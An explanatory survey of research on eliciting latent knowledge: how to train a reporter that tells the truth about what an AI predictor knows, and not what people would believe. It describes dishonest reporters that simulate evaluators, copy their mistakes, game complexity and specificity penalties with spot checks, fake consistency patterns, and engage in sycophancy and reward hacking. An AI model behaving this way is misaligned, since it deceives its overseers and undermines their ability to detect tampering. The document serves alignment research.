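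AI assistants could instead teach people more about the world until they understood everything the predictor has learned. However, gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by many small corrections, may need far fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With realistic resources, the predictor might use facts that even the best-informed people didn't know, and a reporter that simulated those people would miss attacks based on such facts.

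The most speculative proposal is to search automatically for the changes to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the videos. But the picture that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people could not use it to tell whether the diamond was safe. This problem is called ontology mismatch.

These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, looks for methods that would succeed even in the worst case, so it rejects any method that would fail in one plausible situation. Better data might therefore be enough in practice, but nobody has found a way to guarantee it.

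### What happens when feedback is wrong, and when it is right

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of these arguments in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the model gives it the highest probability. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time is honest but not truthful when he passes on one of their mistakes. If a model's observations determine the answer and the model is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so honest answers and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty. But in practice the reward comes from an evaluator who may not know the truth.

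Their main example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels pieces of code, and the model earns a point whenever it matches the label. Let $Y$ be the truth, $E$ the engineer's verdict and $x$ everything the model can see. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, for some $x$,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

A dishonest answer scores higher when the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of timing bug 80 per cent of the time. When the model recognises such a bug, answering "faulty" scores 0.2 points on average and answering "correct" scores 0.8. If the engineer overlooked such bugs only 30 per cent of the time, "faulty" would average 0.7 points and the honest answer would score higher.

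That threshold depends on how the reward works. A reporter trained to state the probability of each label would gain by modelling even the 30 per cent of cases that the engineer gets wrong. This is one reason for Christiano and colleagues' more forgiving penalty.

The first theorem shows that if feedback contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent is a model that earns the highest possible expected reward in all the conditions covered by training. "Evaluation simulator" is a broader term for the human simulator that also covers evaluators that aren't people. More training cannot fix the problem, because a model must copy the mistakes to earn the maximum reward.

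The second theorem covers perfect feedback. Suppose the engineer labels only simple code, and labels it all correctly, but would make mistakes on code written to hide subtle faults. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them.

On the simple code used in training, a model that says whether the code works gives the same answers as a model that says what the engineer would say. The second model therefore gets a perfect training score, and a training method with no preference between models that score equally might return it. When given the deceptive code, that model repeats the engineer's wrong verdict.

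Economists have ways to reward people for revealing what they privately know, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve ELK. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auction takes the bidders' goals as given and hands the winner a real object. Training has to shape the model's goals, and the model must stay honest afterwards, when an honest answer may bring no reward.

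### How much the theorems settle

Both theorems assume a simplified setting in which the model answers questions about the value of a single variable and gives one best guess instead of probabilities. The model shares the developers' vocabulary, so there is no ontology mismatch, and it is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator has an accurate picture of the world and answers in good faith. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the best policy changes with conditions and that an answer affects nothing except the reward. Even then, it covers almost all environments rather than all of them.

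Several of these assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would really be, so relaxing them is unlikely to make correct feedback sufficient. Relaxing the assumption of perfect optimisation might help, however, because real models don't earn the maximum possible reward, and one that falls short may not copy all of the evaluator's mistakes.

The theorem about perfect feedback depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between the two reporters. It shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Actual training methods reach some solutions more easily than others, which may favour either reporter. In practice, something other than behaviour on checkable cases must decide between them. Candidates include a penalty on complexity or computing time, a limit on what the reporter can learn about people, and direct inspection of its internal workings.

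*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that training on flawless data may favour the objective "figure out the answer" over "predict what people think", because the second adds a step and so seems less simple to learn. The danger the post identifies is that a reporter might ignore the predictor and work out answers for itself, much as a person would. Such a reporter isn't trying to please anyone, but it lacks the knowledge to answer questions harder than those it trained on.

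On this view, developers need both the right objective and a reporter structured to look up its answers in the predictor. Such a reporter may be hard to find if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, because translating them could be more complex than imitating human reasoning. A reporter that conceals what the predictor represents and one that never consults the predictor would both fail to report the perfect fake. Friedl and colleagues' theorems do not distinguish between the two, because they treat the whole system as a single agent with one set of beliefs.

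### Extrapolating to better evaluators

After describing ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Several involved training a reporter on the answers of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would generalise to the truth. ARC's *ELK prize results* writes the evaluators as $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$. The first might be a person who glances at the video, and the last a team that has investigated for weeks.

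ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to simulate $H(M)$ for some $M$ larger than $N$, an evaluator more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. This reporter would miss any tampering that $H(M)$ would miss, yet if it is simpler and faster than direct translation, nothing in training would favour the translator.

Developers could try to prevent this by tagging each answer with the number of the evaluator who gave it. The reporter would then have to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes, so no single $H(M)$ would fit the data. The reporter would have to learn a rule that turns any $n$ into the answers of $H(n)$, and developers could then ask for the answers for a very large $n$. But the simplest such rule may be a model of how people produced the labels. Nobody produced a label tagged with an $n$ of a million, so the rule could do anything there, and might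 treat the number as a typing error.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tested a version of tagging that uses words and percentages. Each training prompt describes the evaluator whose standards the answer should meet. When the trained model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on deliberately slanted political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the responses from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each prompt included a label naming the viewpoint. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model related to Sonnet, judged whether the trained model's responses to 1,350 new pairs of prompts treated opposing sides equally.

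The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. A number $s$ set how much the evaluator rewarded agreement:

| | Model answers "correct" | Model answers "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| User is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

When $s$ is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it. In training, $s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model was given a label describing its value. At test time, the label described an evaluator with an $s$ of zero. Both experiments included a control group trained with the same labels in random order, to check whether extra text in the prompt alone changed the results.

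| | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong agreement on arithmetic | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on arithmetic | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The correct labels clearly helped, and the shuffled labels did not. But the political model was still much less even-handed than before training, so the method limited the damage from biased data without undoing it. The model also refused requests less often than before training, in 0.5 per cent of responses, down from 8.7 per cent. Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may have favoured text in the style of a related model.

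The arithmetic result was unreliable. The researchers repeated the training nine times with the same feedback, changing only the random seed. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as it had been.

Neither experiment tests ARC's counterexample, which concerns a mistake that every evaluator in the series shares and no label describes. Whenever $s$ was below 1, correcting a wrong answer earned more than agreeing with it, so some of the training evaluators rewarded the right behaviour. Given a label of zero, the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. In the political experiment, the slanted writers erred in opposite directions, and the model had learned what "unbiased" means before the experiment began.

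Another entry in ARC's competition proposed strengthening the predictor in small steps instead. With a very simple predictor, direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter would need only a small update to keep up. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar hope, that a model made honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of representing the world. The reporter then needs a translator for the new representation all at once, and adding a human simulator there may be easier. The reporter's honesty could then depend on how the predictor stores the relevant fact.

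### How trained models have generalised

Experiments can show what models tend to do when feedback leaves the answer open. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. As Harris and colleagues recount, the strong models avoided some of their teachers' errors but copied others. They did better if they had first trained without labels on material related to the task, which probably made the intended concept easier to learn. These results are consistent with Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes, because a student that corrects its teacher's predictable errors earns less than the maximum reward, and the theorem covers only models that earn the maximum.

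Two other projects came closer to the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provided four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. The task is to tell real successes from tampering when every measurement is positive. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic errors. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. So a model can still represent the truth after learning to say something else, at least when researchers have deliberately trained it to make errors.

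Later work has extracted other kinds of hidden information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They call this a proof of concept, and the task was fairly easy because they knew the model was hiding a single word.

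*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reviews the model's work. Most of its measurements come from one model that Anthropic built for such tests, and they concern reward hacking, so performance on other kinds of misbehaviour is unknown. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review but then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict. A developer who based the reward only on the verdict would therefore be using the less reliable part of the output. Users could also trick the persona into misbehaving, though small changes to its instructions made this harder.

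If human labels cause the problem, another option is to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. In one test, models had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which they greatly outperform people. Prompting them with weak human labels failed to bring out their full ability. But the method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

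Truth is not always the concept that stands out most. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some of their methods used no labels for the task. Others followed a small-scale version of the SmartVault training strategy, learning from labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and then having to generalise to harder questions.

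In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. Every method except one family of ensembles produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. People's beliefs and political leanings apparently stood out more than truth, and these features would lead a reporter towards simulating people.

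Rare failures were hard to detect. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets of computer commands that contained 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, then tested whether they ranked malicious commands as more suspicious than safe ones. Each method's score was how often it ranked a random malicious example above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that used those training examples scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Larger models may make honest generalisation easier, but this is a single comparison.

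The methods also failed to signal when a question had no factual answer, scoring statements of political values about as confidently as mathematics. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. The tests left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong training, the models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and some of the datasets were artificial. Newer models and methods might do better.

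Canavan and colleagues could count these failures because they had the right answers for every test. Someone using the same methods to detect crimes that people would not notice would have no such answers, and might not discover that the evaluator had learned the wrong concept until it failed catastrophically.

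## Does penalising complexity or computing time favour the honest evaluator?

A penalty on complexity or computing time favours the honest evaluator, the direct translator, only when it is simpler or faster to run than the human simulator. The direct translator is simpler when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. If the concepts are far enough apart, translating them is more complex than simulating a person, and a complexity penalty favours the simulator. Penalties on computing time are harder to get around, but ARC found a possible way to do so. Experiments on small networks show that a complexity penalty can change which rule a network learns, though it sometimes replaces a correct rule with a shorter one that is slightly wrong.

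### A charge for complexity

The two reporters give the same answers on every case people can check, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to separate them by how they work. Their simplest idea is to add a complexity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, to the reporter's answer error. If the labels contain no mistakes, the simpler reporter then has the lower total, however small $\lambda$ is.

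At first, the translator seems simpler than the simulator. To work out what a person would conclude from a video, the simulator needs a full model of how people understand the world, including every concept, the relations between concepts, and a way to infer events from footage. The translator needs only a dictionary that matches each human concept to a pattern in the predictor's internal state.

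But the simulator's complexity depends only on people, whereas the translator's dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 100 units, and the translator needs 20 units for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The translator is then more complex than the simulator if there are more than five layers. A predictor that represents the world as molecules would be some layers away from everyday objects, and one that represents it as atoms or physical fields would be further away.

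| Layers of abstraction | Cost of translator | Cost of simulator | Reporter the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 100 | Translator |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | Simulator |

A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it multiplies both costs.

Christiano and colleagues make the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The translator stores the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so an object with twice as many cells needs an entry twice as long. The simulator stores only people's rules for how objects behave, and "moves diagonally" is about as short for a huge object as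 for a tiny one. If the objects are large enough, the simulator has the shorter description.

### How different could the predictor's concepts be?

The layers of physics are a clean example of ontology mismatch, but Christiano and colleagues don't think this kind of mismatch is likely. It also can't deepen indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. A predictor might instead use concepts more abstract than ours. For example, it could forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any one person believes.

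Their main worry is a messier mismatch, in which the predictor relies on patterns that people would not recognise as concepts at all. In 2021 they pointed out that researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but not many others. They thought these models might still turn out to use mostly human concepts, but that models might also become harder to understand as they surpassed people. In that case, translation could be very complex even for a single question.

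### Can translation become more complex than the predictor?

Any training process can search only up to some level of complexity, so if translation can be arbitrarily complex, training may never find the translator, with or without a penalty. Christiano replied that the translator should grow with the predictor but need not outgrow it. A translator with 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity would still grow without limit as predictors did, but learning the two together would be only slightly harder than learning the predictor alone.

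His argument depends on an informal definition of knowledge, under which a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and predicts better as a result. The translator then has to cover only the parts of the predictor that use facts in this way, with some extra complexity for the human concepts.

Critics found this definition too narrow. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without calculating whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would have to do that calculation itself, and other questions could require much longer ones. Also, if the predictor has calculated that a screen will cover the camera, what happens behind the screen may no longer affect its forecast, so by this definition it might not know about a theft there.

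One proposed alternative defines knowledge by how hard it is to extract. A predictor knows the answer to a question if some program can read it off the predictor's state correctly in every case it claims to decide, and the program is short and fast enough that

$$K + \log_2 T < L$$

where $K$ is the program's length, $T$ its running time and $L$ a chosen limit. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps has a total of 6 + 3, or 9. An encrypted book contains plenty of information, but without the key no short, fast program can extract it, so the owner doesn't know what it says. This definition has its own gap, since a program that is right 95 per cent of the time counts for nothing.

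Even if Christiano is right about the limit, a complexity penalty can still favour the simulator, because his reply concerns only whether training could find the translator. Suppose the simulator has a fixed complexity of 100 units and the translator's complexity is 0.1 per cent of the predictor's. The simulator is then the simpler of the two once the predictor's complexity exceeds 100,000 units.

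A stronger defence is that the simulator's penalty isn't fixed. The simulator has to simulate a person whom AI assistants have taught as much as the developers' resources allow, and developers with a larger predictor have the resources to teach more. Suppose this adds 10 units to the simulator's penalty for each layer of abstraction. The translator's penalty then stays lower up to ten layers instead of five. If it adds 20 units or more per layer, the translator's penalty is always lower.

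Christiano agreed that the simulator would need more computation, but he doubted that its complexity would keep rising. There may be a limit to the understanding people can reach through science, however much help they have. He also expected the assistants to share most of their parameters with the predictor, so they might contain little that the predictor didn't already. He thought penalising computing time was more promising. Ruling out bad reporters might take fairly few high-quality examples, so developers could use a great deal of computation on each.

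### A charge for computing time

Penalising computing time, or strictly limiting it, should favour the translator over the simulator. The translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to process a person's picture of the world to answer even one question.

Looking things up can also be slow. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, answering almost any question may mean checking many of them. But the simulator's computing time may grow too, because it has to draw the best conclusions it can from the evidence, and some evidence is very hard to interpret. The predictor has already done that reasoning to make its forecast, and only the translator can reuse it.

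The penalty fails if the training questions are too easy. If a modest amount of reasoning can reproduce every human answer in the training data, the simulator's computing time stops growing, and once the predictor is large enough, translating takes longer than simulating. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them. The simulator couldn't decrypt an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would have no answer to look up. Developers would need questions that the predictor must solve to forecast the video, but that would take much longer to solve from the video alone.

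Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset like this, and they thought penalising computing time was much more promising than penalising complexity. They also pointed out that honesty doesn't have to be the fastest strategy overall. If translation were only a useful step, the fastest reporter would still contain a translator, which developers might be able to extract.

### A charge for waiting until the end

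The predictor works out the events first and forecasts the resulting video last. The simulator needs that forecast, while the translator needs only the events. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising the reporter for all the computation used to produce the predictor variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. Without the second penalty, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take little computation, and redo the rest of the work itself.

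Suppose a robber covers the camera with a fake picture and steals the diamond at minute 10, and the picture tears at minute 50. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "stolen" once the calculation reaches minute 10. The simulator can't determine whether a person will notice until the calculation reaches minute 50, so it needs 40 more minutes of predicted events.

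The order of events can also favour dishonesty. Suppose a different robber tampers with the camera at minute 5, without anyone ever noticing, and takes the diamond at minute 10. By minute 5, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it will be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Here it would give the wrong answer five minutes before the translator could give the right one. The penalty will favour this shortcut if it saves time on any training case.

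Several entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) competition proposed other ways of limiting what the reporter reads. Some penalised it for the number of variables it used, but let it choose them as it went along. ARC objected, much as before, that the reporter may need fewer variables to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true.

Another approach was to fix in advance a small set of variables for each question. That works if the predictor always stores the same fact in the same place. But a predictor might add claims about the world to a list as it infers them. The diamond's location could then be the third item in one case and the nine-hundredth in another, so no small fixed set would always contain it.

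### A charge for working with many predictors

The translator depends on how a particular predictor represents information. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce nonsense if another predictor used those variables for something else. The simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a specificity penalty, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty would be 10 for a reporter that worked with 1,024 predictors and zero for one that worked with a single predictor.

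The penalty is less arbitrary than it looks, because the translator links human thinking to the predictor. Anyone who already knows how people think can therefore learn a lot about the predictor from the translator. This lets the translator's description also serve as part of the predictor's, so describing the two together is shorter than describing them separately.

Suppose translation is now ten layers deep and takes 200 units to describe, while the simulator still takes 100. If the predictor takes 1,000 units and the dictionary supplies 150 of them, the predictor and translator together take 1,000 + 200 − 150, or 1,050. The predictor and simulator take 1,100, so the complexity penalty favours the translator even though it is twice as complex as the simulator.

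This can't work if the predictor is very simple. If its full description takes 50 units, the dictionary can save at most 50, so the totals are 200 with the translator and 150 with the simulator. A predictor can be simple to describe and still be far from human concepts. For example, one based on low-level physics might apply the same few laws to an enormous number of atoms.

A dishonest reporter could also game the penalty directly by memorising what its own predictor looks like and running a few spot checks before each answer. If the checks passed, it would answer as the simulator does, and if they failed, it would answer nonsense. It would then work with only one predictor and avoid almost all of the penalty. Memorising the predictor would take many resources if it were complicated, but few if it were simple.

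Any real predictor must also describe the starting conditions, including the people in them, so it can't be as simple as a few laws of physics. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty favour the honest evaluator, because a simulator's model of people helps describe that part of the predictor just as well.

Two competition entries proposed penalising a reporter if a small change would make it work with many predictors, since removing the spot checks would be such a change. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter's workings could be scrambled so that nobody could easily remove the checks. If simulation is much less demanding than translation, even a scrambled simulator could be less demanding than the translator.

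### Small steps through a sequence of predictors

All these penalties apply to complete reporters. Under the proposal to strengthen the predictor in small steps, the penalty would apply only to the change from one reporter to the next. That penalty should be small if the dictionary needs only a little updating each time.

But a small change in the forecasts can require a large change in the dictionary. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that starts with one way of making forecasts and gradually averages in another. In the Game of Life, it might first track whole objects, then also track individual cells. At first the new method might get only 1 per cent of the weight, so the forecasts would hardly change, but the translator would need a whole new dictionary to use it. If that dictionary added 120 units to the penalty and a simulator for the same part added only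 100, the penalty would favour adding the simulator.

A defender might answer that the predictor would itself need to translate between the two methods, for example to simulate a crowded region in finer detail, and that the reporter could reuse that translation. ARC doubted that the predictor would learn to translate in the hard cases, where translation is more complex than either forecasting method. There the predictor could probably improve its forecasts more by adding the same complexity to the new method until it replaced the old one.

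### What ARC still thought promising

All of these penalties failed in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues were still fairly optimistic in 2021. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favoured the translator. By the end, several of their penalties did so in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental obstacle remained.

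They were still hopeful about penalties on computing time, including the penalty for late stages of prediction, especially when combined with checks for consistency between answers. Suppose the predictor has learned, though people have not, that repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory helps to corrupt the camera. A plan that includes this step has a 49 per cent chance of leading to tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

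The translator reports the two events 49 per cent and 1 per cent of the time, and treats them as independent. The simulator starts from the video, which shows a safe diamond half the time. A person would find tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each about 25 per cent of the time but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. Developers could penalise this suspicious pattern without knowing what the memory step does.

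A dishonest reporter could try to fake the right pattern, but it would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases without knowing which ones the developers would compare. This might take longer than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a quick way to cheat usually exists, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

They also considered the case where the fastest dishonest reporter contained both a translator and shortcuts, such as answering "safe" once people are certain to be fooled. They thought it plausible, though less likely than not, that better penalties would produce such reporters. In that case, they suggested, people with AI assistance could try to learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces, then keep only the translator.

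They thought the specificity penalty was promising whenever the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which seemed to them the usual case. For simple predictors, they suggested shortening the dictionary instead. Its entry for "diamond" might contain only the facts that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, and a search would then find the pattern in the predictor that fits those facts. It is hard to describe the range of patterns to search without including the simulator, and they didn't know whether a suitable description exists.

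If developers had to act at short notice, one option would be to train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter detected tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely simulating people, so developers would take seriously any alarm that a person would not have raised, even if it came from only one reporter. They would then need only one honest reporter among many, though this reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

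In 2021, the Alignment Research Center was most excited about an approach that was also its vaguest. It builds on a difference between the two reporters, which both give answers that fit together in the ways people expect, but for different reasons. The translator's answers fit together because the predictor contains matching structure, while the simulator's fit together because it searches for a story that makes sense to a person. The Center later pursued this idea by looking for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output, using moving patterns in the Game of Life as a simple test case.

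### How simplicity changes what a network learns

Networks favour simple rules even without a penalty. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave random weights to networks that compute true-or-false functions and found that the networks tended to compute functions with short descriptions. This tendency helps a network generalise only if the right answer also has a short description. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that recent theories measure the simplicity of individual networks but do not prove that simpler ones generalise better.

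The amount of training data also affects which rule wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is

$$\text{length of the rule} + N \times \text{average error per example}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the error is the number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's predictions. A longer rule costs more at the outset but can pay for itself if it makes smaller errors on enough examples.

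The test used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether each digit was above or below 5. The digit's shape was the proper clue. Its colour was a simple but unreliable one, and a watermark showed which source the image came from, though using it meant memorising many different patterns. Suppose the colour rule takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per image, the shape rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.1, and a rule that also uses the watermark takes 1,000 bits and leaves no error. Counting both the rule and its errors, the colour rule gives the shortest total up to 225 images, the shape rule from there to 9,000, and the watermark rule after that. The colour and watermark rules can both fail on images from a new source, so in this example a network would need an intermediate amount of data to learn the shape rule.

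Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from one clue to another in the order this theory predicts. A preference for simplicity can therefore either prevent a network from learning the right rule or keep it from learning a complicated wrong one.

The same arithmetic suggests that more correctly labelled data would not change which reporter is favoured. Both reporters make identical errors on those cases, so each new example adds the same amount to both totals, and only the length of the rule matters. Predictable labelling mistakes add only to the translator's total. At three layers of abstraction, the translator in the earlier example is 40 units shorter than the simulator. If we count those units as bits, and one label in 10,000 has a mistake that adds 10 bits to the translator's total, its advantage disappears after 40,000 examples. Beyond that point, more data of the same quality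 favours the simulator.

An explicit penalty is hard to add because nobody can compute the length of a network's shortest description. Developers usually penalise the size of its weights instead, a method called weight decay. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives this some theoretical support by relating the smallest weights with which a network can compute a function to the length of the shortest program for that function. With a suitable penalty strength, weight decay therefore approaches the best possible compression as the rule behind the data becomes more complex.

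Small networks did not behave as well in experiments by Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They point out that a small weight can still contain a lot of information in its decimal places. They write each weight as a fraction and penalise it for the digits this takes, so 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, gets a larger penalty than 0.1, or 1/10, even though it is a smaller number.

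They tested the penalties on artificial languages with exact rules, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. Each experiment began with a network that already predicted the language perfectly. A search procedure then made random changes to the network and kept those that improved its training score, which included the penalty. The table shows how much higher the prediction error on test strings was than the lowest achievable error, for four of the six languages.

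| Language | Description length | Absolute size of weights | Squared size of weights | No penalty, but a size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Simple English sentences | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

With the other methods, the networks generally fitted the training strings better than the perfect network did, but they became larger and made worse predictions on new strings. The gaps were smaller in the remaining two languages. They were also much smaller when the search could change the weights but not the network's structure. In that case, they were no more than 1.3 per cent in the three simplest languages.

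The experiments show that the right penalty can preserve a correct rule, but not that training would find one from scratch. Abudy and colleagues had to search by random mutation because their penalty does not work with gradient descent. None of their experiments penalised computing time or involved a choice between telling the truth and predicting what people believe.

Two of the results suggest what could happen to a translator with a long dictionary. In both, the search started from a perfect network, and the description-length penalty led it to a shorter one that made mistakes. For two kinds of bracket, the network shrank from 579 bits to 327. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to describe the training data, so its total score was much better, but it was no longer exactly right. For the English sentences, the network shrank from 870 bits to 414, and the shorter one gave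 zero probability to something that could occur in the language.

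## Does it help to keep a predictor of human judgement outside the evaluator?

Keeping a predictor of human judgement outside the evaluator does not by itself make the evaluator honest. If the evaluator can call on a separate human model (a model that predicts what people would conclude), a complexity penalty becomes more likely to favour the human simulator, because the simulator no longer has to contain its own human model. Researchers have therefore looked for other uses for a separate human model. It might make honest answers easier to learn, take over part of the forecasting, help to detect simulators, or correct for raters' mistaken beliefs. There are counterexamples to the first three ideas, and the fourth has a theory but no experiments.

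### Why a free human model favours the simulator

In the earlier example, the simulator had a complexity of 100 units. Suppose 95 units describe a model of how people think, and the other 5 describe how to show that model the video and read off its answer. If developers supply the human model as a separate module and penalise only the reporter, the simulator's penalty falls from 100 to 5. The translator's penalty is 20 units per layer of abstraction, so it is now higher than the simulator's even with one layer, whereas before it was higher only with more than five. Including the module in the penalty would only restore the original totals.

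The simulator can get this reduction in its length penalty even if nobody builds a separate module, because a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them must already contain some model of people, and a reporter can reuse it.

The translator may also be simpler when it can use a model of people, because that model includes a lot about what their words mean. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, thinks this could well leave neither reporter with an advantage, but gives two cases where it would not. If the human model works at the level of neurons, a translator can't easily extract the meanings of words from it. If the model includes people's biases, the simplest way to reuse its word meanings also copies their mistakes, and the translator then gives the same answers as a simulator.

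### Making honest answers pay for themselves

In the summer of 2021, Christiano proposed a way to cancel the simulator's advantage. His scheme trains one network with a shared predictor and two output heads. One head translates what the predictor represents, and the other reports what a person would say. Training fills in the network in two stages:

1. It chooses both heads and part of the predictor, but leaves out the facts about how people answer questions.
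2. It fills in the rest, including the human model, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

The heads agree only if the human model describes someone who uses language correctly and gets these questions right. Once the translator head is in place, it therefore rules out nearly all possible human models, and the network needs fewer bits to specify the right one. If only one candidate in 1,024 passes a test, knowing that it passed saves 10 bits of description, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The explainer *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* gives the general rule as a probability. In bits, it becomes

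$$\text{total} = L(a) + L(b) - \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{agree} \mid a)}$$

where $a$ is what the first stage chooses, $b$ is what the second stage fills in, and $L$ is the length of a description.

Christiano's example has a predictor that takes a trillion bits, a translator head that takes 10,000 and a simulator head that takes 1,000.

| Network | Bits needed beyond the trillion |
|---|---|
| Simulator head only | 1,000 |
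| Translator head only | 10,000 |
| Both heads, with no agreement condition | 11,000 |
| Both heads, with the agreement condition | 1,000 |

The last row assumes that a randomly chosen human model is as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen translator head. The condition then saves 10,000 bits, exactly as many as the translator head added. With two simulator heads, the condition would save nothing, since the heads agree whatever the human model is like.

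Under an ordinary complexity penalty, a program could achieve the same reduction in complexity only by searching for a suitable human model every time it answered a question, which would be far too slow. Christiano's scheme does that search during training. He expected developers to approximate it by alternating small updates to the two sets of parameters, much as they already do when they train two networks against each other.

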